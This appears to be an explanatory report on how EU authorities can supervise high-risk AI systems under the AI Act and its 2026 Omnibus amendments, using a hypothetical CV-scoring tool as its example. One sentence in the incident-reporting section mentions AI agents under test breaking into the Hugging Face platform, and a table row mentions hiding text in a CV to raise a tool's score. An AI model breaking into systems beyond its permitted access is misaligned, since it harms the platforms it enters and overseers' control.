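# What regulators can see of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

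## Who supervises high-risk AI systems, and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices and imposes transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Its most extensive requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include AI that assists in surgery and software that sorts job applications. The Act does not regulate most other AI software. The European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

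To enforce the rules on high-risk systems, public authorities can require companies to hand over documents, data and, in some circumstances, source code. It is less clear whether an authority could judge a system even with all of this. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists this difficulty among the reasons for the law. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so they may struggle to tell whether a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

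### A law modelled on product safety

The Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys. A toy manufacturer usually needs no permit. It checks its own product against the legal requirements, affixes the CE marking to show that the product meets them, and starts selling. Inspectors may check the toy later, and they can take it off the market if it doesn't meet the requirements.

For AI, the provider is in the manufacturer's position. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before it starts selling. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils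 the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Those requirements cover matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, the provider does this assessment alone. An outside examiner, called a notified body, must take part only for some systems. Among the listed uses, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems, according to recital 43 in the preamble of the amending regulation. So the first outsider to look at the evidence may well be an inspector, when the system is already making decisions about people.

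Those inspections follow Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's existing law on checking products. The AI Act extends every reference to a product in that law to include AI systems.

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is under Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment tightened the definition of "safety component" to cover components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as one.

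The other way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. This classification depends on the system's use, regardless of any physical product it is part of.

AI in machinery has largely left this scheme. The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery law into Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, not including the article on market surveillance. An inspector examining the AI that controls an industrial robot must therefore rely on machinery law for powers of access. The Commission has to add matching health and safety requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Nine civil-society organisations objected to the move in *The AI Omnibus*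 (2026), a joint position coordinated by the digital-rights network EDRi. They argued that machinery rules were never meant to deal with opacity, bias or the monitoring of workers.

### The hiring example and its supervisors

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. A firm sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant. The firm did not build the language model that reads the applications, but pays another company for access to it. That company offers the same model to many other customers. An employer buys the tool and uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The firm made its first sale in the EU in February 2028.

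The firm is the provider of the tool. The employer is its deployer, the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional capacity. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can do many different tasks and serve as a basis for other firms' systems. The company that develops it is the model's provider. The tool is high-risk under Annex III because it evaluates job applicants. The Act would still apply if the firm had its offices outside Europe, since it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market.

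Four kinds of supervisor appear in the Act:

- A market surveillance authority is the national authority that checks AI systems on the market or in use, and it can order corrections or withdrawal.
- A notified body is an independent organisation, officially designated, that examines certain systems before providers sell them.
- A fundamental-rights authority is a national body that enforces EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as an equality body or a data protection authority.
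- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and, since 2026, some AI systems.

The market surveillance authority matters most for what follows. *Article 74*, as reproduced by the European Commission, assigns that role according to the type of system. For AI in a regulated product, it is normally the authority that already oversees that product. Financial supervisors cover AI that regulated financial institutions use in direct connection with their services, which would include a bank's credit scoring but presumably not its recruitment software. For law enforcement, migration and justice, member states must choose the data protection authority or another body appointed under equivalent conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

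Hiring tools have no reserved supervisor of this kind, so each member state decides who checks them. In the hiring example, a national authority supervises the tool because the tool and the language model come from unrelated companies. If both came from the same corporate group, the AI Office would have exclusive competence over the provider. In this example, the AI Office supervises only the language model, so a national authority and an EU authority share responsibility for what the employer experiences as a single piece of software.

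### When the rules apply

The starting dates are in Article 113, which the Omnibus rewrote. The table follows the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, governance and confidentiality, and most rules on penalties |
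| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the chapter on enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The core high-risk rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of providers and deployers. The powers of market surveillance authorities are in Chapter IX and took effect before those sections. The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the next day.

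Authorities therefore have powers of access sixteen months before the Annex III duties begin and two years before the Annex I duties do. In the meantime they have other rules to enforce, which *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, lists as the banned practices, the obligations for general-purpose AI models, the transparency rules and the duty to support AI literacy among staff. For example, an authority could already investigate an employer for using software that reads workers' emotions, because the Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

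But authorities can make little use of these powers yet to supervise high-risk systems as such, because most of the rules specific to those systems do not apply yet. An authority may demand full access to a provider's documentation, but the provider does not yet have to compile the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system. An authority may ask for source code only where it needs the code to assess conformity with Section 2, which does not yet apply. Most of Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, also does not apply until the same dates.

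### Systems already on the market

The duties will not cover every high-risk system already in use when they start. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including both providers and deployers, of a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The Act's bans apply to these systems even if their design does not change.

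The exemption is wide in two respects. First, it applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy sold. According to recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider may keep supplying units of the same design without new obligations or certification. Second, the paragraph disapplies "this Regulation", not only the duties in Chapter III. Taken literally, that would also remove the Act's powers of access, and an authority that wanted to inspect an old, unchanged hiring tool would have to rely on some other law.

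In the hiring example, the firm made its first sale in February 2028, two months after the cut-off for Annex III, so the full set of rules applies. If it had sold the same tool to one customer in November 2027, it could have kept selling it to others without being subject to the high-risk rules, as long as the design stayed the same.

The length of that period is hard to predict. The recital first makes the exemption depend on a design that "remains unchanged", then provides that a "significant change" ends it, which leaves the effect of a smaller change unclear. The exemption is especially uncertain for a tool that runs on another company's language model. If that company retires the model and the firm has to switch to its successor, the tool's scores may change even though the firm has not altered its own code. An authority would have good grounds for calling that a significant change,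 though the firm would have an interest in disputing it.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The deadline was the same in the old version of the paragraph, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows beside the new one. The Omnibus changed the launch cut-off for other systems to qualify for the indefinite exemption. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems, and it now depends on when Chapter III starts to apply. This extends the period for exempt launches by sixteen months for Annex III systems and, on the natural reading, by two years for Annex I systems.

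### The dispute over the delay

Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. The amendment took effect six days before the first of those dates. The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay in recitals 2 and 40. The technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into something a company can test against were late, as was other guidance. Member states were also late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The legislators thought that keeping the old dates would have added costs that outweighed the benefits and put the effective application of the rules at risk.

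The second reason seems stronger. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the Commission's original proposal, Caroli pointed out that standards are voluntary and that a provider can show compliance in other ways. The Act does legally require a working enforcement structure in each member state, and Caroli considered the states' delays the more substantial factor. It is somewhat uncomfortable that governments' failure to appoint supervisors became a reason to postpone the rules those supervisors would enforce.

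EDRi and its co-signatories would have preferred guidance and properly funded authorities to a postponement. Their sharpest objection is that the delay rewards launching early, because under Article 111(2) a provider that launches before the new deadline may escape the high-risk duties. The text supports this objection, and the reward is larger than it first appears because launching a single unit before the deadline is enough. It is unclear how many providers will do this. The exemption lasts only while the design stays the same, and since models go out of date within months, freezing a product could cost more than complying. The incentive is probably strongest for simple scoring tools that rarely change and can stay in use for many years.

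People who think the Act asks too much have a different complaint. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued that new dates don't fix the real defects, which are unfinished standards, too few qualified notified bodies, and uncertainty about how the authorities will work together. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end of 2027. According to its published answers on the Act, the European Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by a final date at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless Parliament and the Council vote for another postponement.

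## What an authority has to establish

An inspector who opens a case on a high-risk system has to establish whether it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and whether it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can pass one test and fail the other. The inspector may be able to answer both questions without knowing exactly how the system produces its outputs.

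### Transparent to whom?

Transparency towards authorities means that an authority can get what it needs to answer those two questions, in a form it can use. Its main basis is Article 11, which requires the provider to write technical documentation that demonstrates the system's conformity and gives authorities the information to check it "in a clear and comprehensive form". Under Article 16(k), the provider must also demonstrate conformity whenever an authority makes a reasoned request.

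Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. The public gets much less information. The provider of a hiring tool registers it in a public EU database, and the employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool.

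Explainability is a property of the system, regardless of who is looking at it. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the draft Act with research on explainable AI. They call a system explainable if it automatically generates something in the form of an explanation along with its output. An interpretable system, such as a linear formula for predicting a country's population, is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow without a generated explanation. They argue that researchers in explainable AI tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, while in law it is a means to other ends, above all accountability.

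In the hiring example, suppose the tool prints two sentences under each score, saying that the applicant has led a team but has never worked in logistics. Recruiters find this useful, and the tool is explainable in the sense above. But if the firm never compared the scores of men and women, an inspector cannot tell from its file whether the tool discriminates. Conversely, the firm might give the authority careful test results for every group of applicants, while the recruiter sees only "61" with no guidance on what the number means. The authority could then judge the tool's accuracy, but the lack of guidance for the recruiter would breach Article 13.

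### Requirements without numbers

Four articles contain most of what an inspector has to judge. The wording below comes from the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up.

| Article | What the Act requires | What an inspector of the hiring tool must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable" | How many good applicants may the tool wrongly reject? |
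| 10, data governance | Data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" | Do the test applications resemble the ones that employers receive? |
| 14, human oversight | A system that people can effectively oversee | Do recruiters overrule the score when they should? |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate level" of each | How accurate is accurate enough, and can applicants raise their scores by hiding text in a CV? |

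None of the four sets a numerical threshold for compliance. Article 14(5) comes closest, generally requiring two people to verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that were defined beforehand and are "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it lets the provider choose them. An inspector can therefore check that the provider set its threshold before testing and that the system met it, but it is much harder to judge whether the threshold was strict enough. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method of certifying AI systems, no major regulatory framework, in the EU or elsewhere, has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

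*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring accuracy requires judgement. A developer has to choose a metric, decide how to balance it against other metrics, pick the data to measure it on, and decide what score is sufficient. Each choice includes a judgement about which errors matter most. The paper's main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer so rare that a program that never detected it would still be right almost every time.

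The same arithmetic applies to job applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is right about 950 people, so its accuracy is 95%. A more useful tool selects 80 people, 40 of whom are suitable. It is wrong about the 40 unsuitable people it selected and the 10 suitable people it missed, so its accuracy is also 95%. The tools differ in recall, the share of suitable people that a tool finds, which is 0% for the first and 80% for the second.

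The useful tool's precision, the share of selected people who are suitable, is 50%. Developers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is about 0.62 here. A tool with 80% precision and 50% recall would get the same F1 score, though it would miss 25 suitable people instead of 10. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that combining metrics makes it harder for an outsider to see which errors the developer was willing to accept.

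The choice of test data can also hide problems. A sample may contain the right proportion of women and the right proportion of black applicants, yet include too few black women to assess how the system performs for them. One could set the passing score by comparing the system with a human doing the same job, but it is unclear whether that should be an average human or the best one. Melanoma researchers have images with expert labels to compare against, but an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so the employer's records alone are not enough to calculate the recall in the example above.

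Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that high-risk uses differ too much for uniform numerical thresholds in the Act to work, and this seems right. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, and a provider who follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced a harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management (the provider's internal procedures), so it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be. A separate standard on accuracy and robustness was still in draft when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote. They expected it to describe how to choose and validate metrics, leaving the hard judgements to providers and eventually authorities.

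The Commission also planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The drafting of standards has been criticized as opaque, and in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

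### What documents can settle

An authority can find some faults from documents alone, but it needs more than documents to prove that a system conforms. Article 83 lists formal faults, such as a missing CE marking, a missing declaration of conformity or unavailable technical documentation. The contents of the file can also show that a system falls short. If the firm's test results are below its own threshold, the inspector hardly needs to run another test.

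*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify what evidence each legal requirement calls for. It sorts the Act's obligations into 11 requirements, breaks those into 48 smaller ones and matches them with 66 verification activities. It labels each activity as either a control, which checks procedures, documents or safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves under set conditions.

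The paper's tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system. Five of the seven activities for robustness and accuracy are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. Eight of the nine activities for privacy and data governance are controls. Looking for gaps in the data and comparing results across protected groups are both tests, but the tables list them under fairness.

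The count does not show that documents are enough for about four-fifths of what an authority has to establish. It depends on how the paper divides up the law, and the paper acknowledges that others could divide it differently. Some entries, such as an independent ethics committee, also go beyond anything the Act plainly requires.

Confirming that a control exists may not show whether the requirement behind it is met. An inspector can confirm from documents that recruiters can override a score. But Article 14 also requires the provider to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. To find out whether they do, someone has to look at what recruiters decide when the score is wrong.

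Even for some of the tests in the list, the assessor checks only whether the provider ran a test, such as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. When Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania, they produced an inventory of evidence for each requirement. They gave no verdict on whether the software conforms, and the list has no pass marks from which to derive one. They conclude that showing conformity takes a combination of controls and tests.

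### From suspicion to correction

Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation must cover all the requirements and obligations in the Act, including those unrelated to the original suspicion. If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform and cooperate with the national body that protects those rights.

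If the authority finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law requires it. That is very little time to retrain a model. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, explaining the alleged breach and passing on the operator's arguments. If neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, the measure stands. If either objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified.

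An authority therefore needs reasons that will hold up before people who never saw the system. But it may not have to prove that the system is faulty. Article 79 covers breaches of any obligation in the Act, and one of those obligations is to demonstrate conformity on request. On a plain reading, a firm that cannot show its hiring tool is accurate enough is in breach, even if the authority cannot show the tool is inaccurate. This could matter a great deal for models that nobody fully understands. It is uncertain how much it would help an authority in practice, because the firm would reply that its evidence is "appropriate", and an authority that disagreed would have to say why.

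Under Article 82, an authority may find after an evaluation that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. After consulting the relevant fundamental-rights authority, it must require the operator to remove that risk. The 15-day limit does not apply, and the authority may set its own deadline. The Commission then reviews whether the measure is justified.

Suppose the firm in the hiring example did everything Section 2 requires, but after a year of use it emerges that the tool gives low scores to people returning from long illnesses. The authority concludes that the firm could not reasonably have foreseen this. It could still require the firm to correct the tool. Its evidence would come mainly from what happened to applicants, since the firm's file would contain nothing about the problem.

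### The argument that access is enough

If the Act's powers of access are to be sufficient for all this, five things have to be true:

1. The authority learns of the system in time to act.
2. It can obtain the material it needs.
3. The material is accurate.
4. The material supports a conclusion about an opaque model, meaning one whose reasons for an output nobody can read off its code or its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
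5. The authority's staff can draw that conclusion.

The argument needs all five premises. Even a perfect file doesn't help an authority that doesn't know the system exists or employs nobody who can understand the file. The premises may hold for a simple scoring formula but fail for a large language model, so a refutation may apply only to some systems.

The claim that authorities learn of high-risk systems in time would be false if these systems typically harmed people for long periods before any authority noticed. One late discovery would not be enough to refute it. The claim that authorities can obtain the material they need would be false if a legal or practical barrier kept back something they cannot decide without. A company that hands over its data late, but before the harm is done, would be a nuisance rather than a barrier of this kind.

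If authorities repeated providers' tests and regularly got materially different results, the claim that the material is accurate would fail. But a file can mislead without containing anything false. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) modelled a vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor pays a penalty only if there is evidence of harm, and easier auditing and closer monitoring both make such evidence more likely.

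In this model, the vendor makes its system only as auditable as the rules require and reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With no independent audits and customers who find it hard to switch, the vendor lowers it to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and also adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact percentages mean little, but the incentive is plausible. A provider could meet every documentation duty honestly and still do much less to prevent harm than a regulator would infer from its file.

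To disprove the claim that an authority can determine whether an opaque model conforms, a critic would need two systems that look the same in every document and test available to the authority, only one of which conforms. Being unable to explain one applicant's score would not disprove the claim, because an authority might establish that a tool is accurate and fair across thousands of applicants without knowing why one of them got 61. The authority also might not need to tell the two systems apart if courts allow it to find that the provider has not demonstrated conformity.

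The remaining question is whether an authority's staff can find a system's faults. Unfilled posts would suggest that they can't, though authorities can hire outside experts. A better test would be to plant known faults in a system, give several authorities full access to it, and count how many they find.

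## How an authority learns that a system exists or has caused harm

Before any inspection, an authority depends on others to tell it about AI systems. Providers must register many systems in a public database, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Anyone who suspects a breach may also complain.

These rules have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but most of them concern high-risk systems, and no hiring tool counts as one until the Annex III rules start in December 2027. On the most natural reading, the provider of a hiring tool has nothing to register or report before then, so there is no evidence yet of how well the scheme works in practice.

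### The register

The European Commission's *Article 49* requires the provider of an Annex III system to register itself and the system in the Commission's database before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. Most of the database must be public and machine-readable under the European Commission's *Article 71*. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and those for policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, is not registered in the database unless it also has a use listed in Annex III, so an authority has to find it through the product.

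*Annex VIII* lists what an entry contains. In the hiring example, the firm would give its name and contact details, the tool's trade name and purpose, a short description of the data the tool uses and how it works, and the countries where it is on sale. The firm would also upload its declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

The employer would not appear in the register, because only public authorities, EU bodies and those acting on their behalf have to register as deployers. A city council that bought the same tool to hire its own staff would have to register that use, with a summary of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The authority can see that the tool is on sale in its country, but it has to ask the firm that sells it which private employers bought it.

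Neither article requires anyone to approve an entry before it appears. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for what looks like a trial version of the database, a provider proves its identity and then fills in an online form. A start-up that hasn't realised its software is high-risk won't be in the database. A tool that went on sale before the cut-off and hasn't changed since probably won't be either, because Article 111(2) exempts such systems from the Act.

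### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is listed in Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this where the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of the four conditions in the table, which come from the European Commission's *Article 6*. The recruitment examples are illustrative.

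| Condition | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Filing applications by vacancy |
| It improves the result of work that a person has already completed | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's written assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Pointing out that a recruiter has started grading more strictly |
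| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating CVs before a recruiter reads them |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. Scoring each applicant is profiling, so the firm in the hiring example would almost certainly lose if it argued that its tool only prepares the recruiter's decision. Software that copies qualifications from CVs into a table is a harder case. It scores nobody, but if it keeps failing to read foreign diplomas, the people who hold them may never get an interview.

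The provider makes this decision alone. It must write down its assessment before the sale, register the system, and give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it.

A market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a provider wrongly classified its system as not high-risk must evaluate the classification. RGPD's *Article 80*, a copy of the legal text on a data-protection website, sets out the procedure. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance, and it may set a deadline. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements faces a fine even if it meets the deadline.

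Under Article 80, a provider that misclassifies a system by honest mistake faces no fine if it corrects the mistake in time. To fine a provider that has since complied, the authority would have to prove why the provider chose the wrong classification, which is hard. A provider in doubt therefore has some reason to claim the exemption and wait.

The authority must also base its evaluation on guidelines that the European Commission was supposed to provide by 2 February 2026. In May the Commission published a draft for feedback, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). In September its help page, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred readers to the draft.

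### What the 2026 amendment removed

The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have ended registration for exempted systems. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected that this would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds. Providers would still have had to write their assessments, but authorities would have had no list of the providers that had written one.

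The legislators kept the registration duty but shortened the database entry. They deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B, which had required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk and a list of the member states where it was on sale. Recital 22 of the amending regulation gives proportionality as the reason. It says that registration remains "crucial", but that systems that pose no significant risk should not carry the same burden.

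That is a weak reason for dropping the summary of grounds. The provider itself has concluded that the risk is low, and the entry exists partly so that others can check that conclusion. Dropping the summary would also save the provider little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway.

An entry now gives the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on. Suppose the providers of fifty recruitment tools claim that their tools perform a "preparatory task". An official in Lisbon cannot tell from the register which of the tools are on sale in Portugal, or why each provider thinks its tool only prepares a decision. She can still request each assessment, as recital 22 confirms, and ask where the tools are sold. Journalists and campaign groups lose more, because Article 6 gives them no right to see the assessment. With the summary,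 they could have alerted the authority to doubtful claims.

### What the provider learns after the sale

Once a high-risk system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system lasts. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, this is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements of Section 2. None of these data go to the authority automatically. But the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority that requests that documentation can see what the provider committed to measuring.

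Before the Omnibus, the Commission had to set a binding template for the monitoring plan. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. As a result, an authority comparing several hiring tools may find that each provider has measured something different.

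The firm in the hiring example also depends on its customers, the employers, to learn whom they interviewed and hired, though it may see every application and score. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant", which leaves employers some room to tell the firm very little.

### Serious incidents

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

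- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. Final deadlines also apply, and they run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The table is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

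| Event | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It must notify the Commission immediately, and if the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to it instead.

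The Commission had to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It missed that deadline, published a draft in September and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one.

In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), "malfunction" is broad enough to include a system's failure to reach the performance stated in its technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. The link to the harm can be indirect, as when a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer then considers only the remaining applicants.

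The Commission took a much narrower view of breaches of fundamental rights. The Act's definition does not require such a breach to be serious, but under the draft, providers would report only those that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Commission was concerned that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action.

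The reporting rules may not cover even a conspicuous event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

### Warnings and complaints

Companies must also warn the authority of some risks even when no serious incident has occurred. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authority. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that its use of the system may present such a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. The Act uses the definition of risk in the EU's law on product checks, so these duties cover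 only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, and the company is the first to judge whether a risk meets that definition.

Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the person harmed, so a trade union could complain about a hiring tool. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article gives the complainant no right to an investigation or a decision. EU whistleblower law also protects employees who report breaches. This protection could matter a good deal, since the person who ran a firm's tests may be the only one who knows something is wrong.

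### A harm with no incident

Suppose the hiring tool gives women slightly lower scores than equally suitable men, and employers who use it interview 20% of the men and 17% of the women. One employer receives 200 applications from each group in a year and interviews 40 men and 34 women. That gap is weak evidence of bias because it could easily arise by chance. Its standard error is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of applicants in each group and *p* is the overall interview rate, here 18.5%. This comes to 3.9 percentage points, more than the gap itself. An unbiased tool would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 44% of the time.

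Fifty such employers together interview 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,700 of 10,000 women. The standard error falls to 0.55 points, and the gap of 3 points is more than five times that, which practically rules out chance. Three hundred women have missed an interview, but each has seen only her own rejection, and each employer has seen a difference of only six people. The firm could find the pattern only if it collects results from its customers and compares them by sex.

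The comparison is harder for ethnicity, because EU law gives data on ethnic origin special protection. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias where strictly necessary. One of the conditions is that no other party may receive or have access to the data. Taken literally, this means the fifty employers could not rely on Article 4a to send the firm records of each applicant's ethnicity. They could presumably send totals, which are enough for the calculation, but the article does not oblige them to collect the data.

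A firm that did find the gap might still decide that it had no serious incident to report. A difference between groups can be lawful if there is a good justification for the criterion that causes it. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that "excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender", which fits a tool that rejects every woman better than one that rejects a few more women than men. The draft also gives no figure for "large scale". Three hundred lost interviews might well qualify, but the firm would have an incentive to argue that they don't.

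If the firm never makes the comparison, it never becomes aware of an incident, and the 15-day reporting period never starts. Not making the comparison may breach the firm's duties on monitoring and data, but the authority would discover this only after opening the file.

The authority does not have to wait for a report. Article 79 requires a suspicion before a full evaluation, but the EU's law on product checks also provides for routine checks of documents. An authority could search the register for recruitment tools and ask every provider for its interview rates by sex. The replies would show which providers had found a gap and which had never looked for one. This seems the most promising way to catch such slow harm, and it is a good reason to keep the register informative. The survey would still miss unregistered tools, and for exempted tools the authority would have to write to providers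 without knowing whether they sell in its country.

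## Technical documentation and logs

An authority that has selected a system from the register, or received a complaint about one, will usually start with the technical documentation and the logs. The provider uses the technical documentation to argue that the system meets the Act's requirements. The logs are records of events that the system makes automatically while it runs.

### The nine points of Annex IV

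The provider must write the technical documentation before placing the system on the market and keep it up to date. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents in nine points. The last column of the table below applies these points to the hiring example.

| Point | What the provider must supply | What an inspector can learn about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, connections to other software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Whether the firm sells the tool to rank applicants or only to sort them, and which version the file covers |
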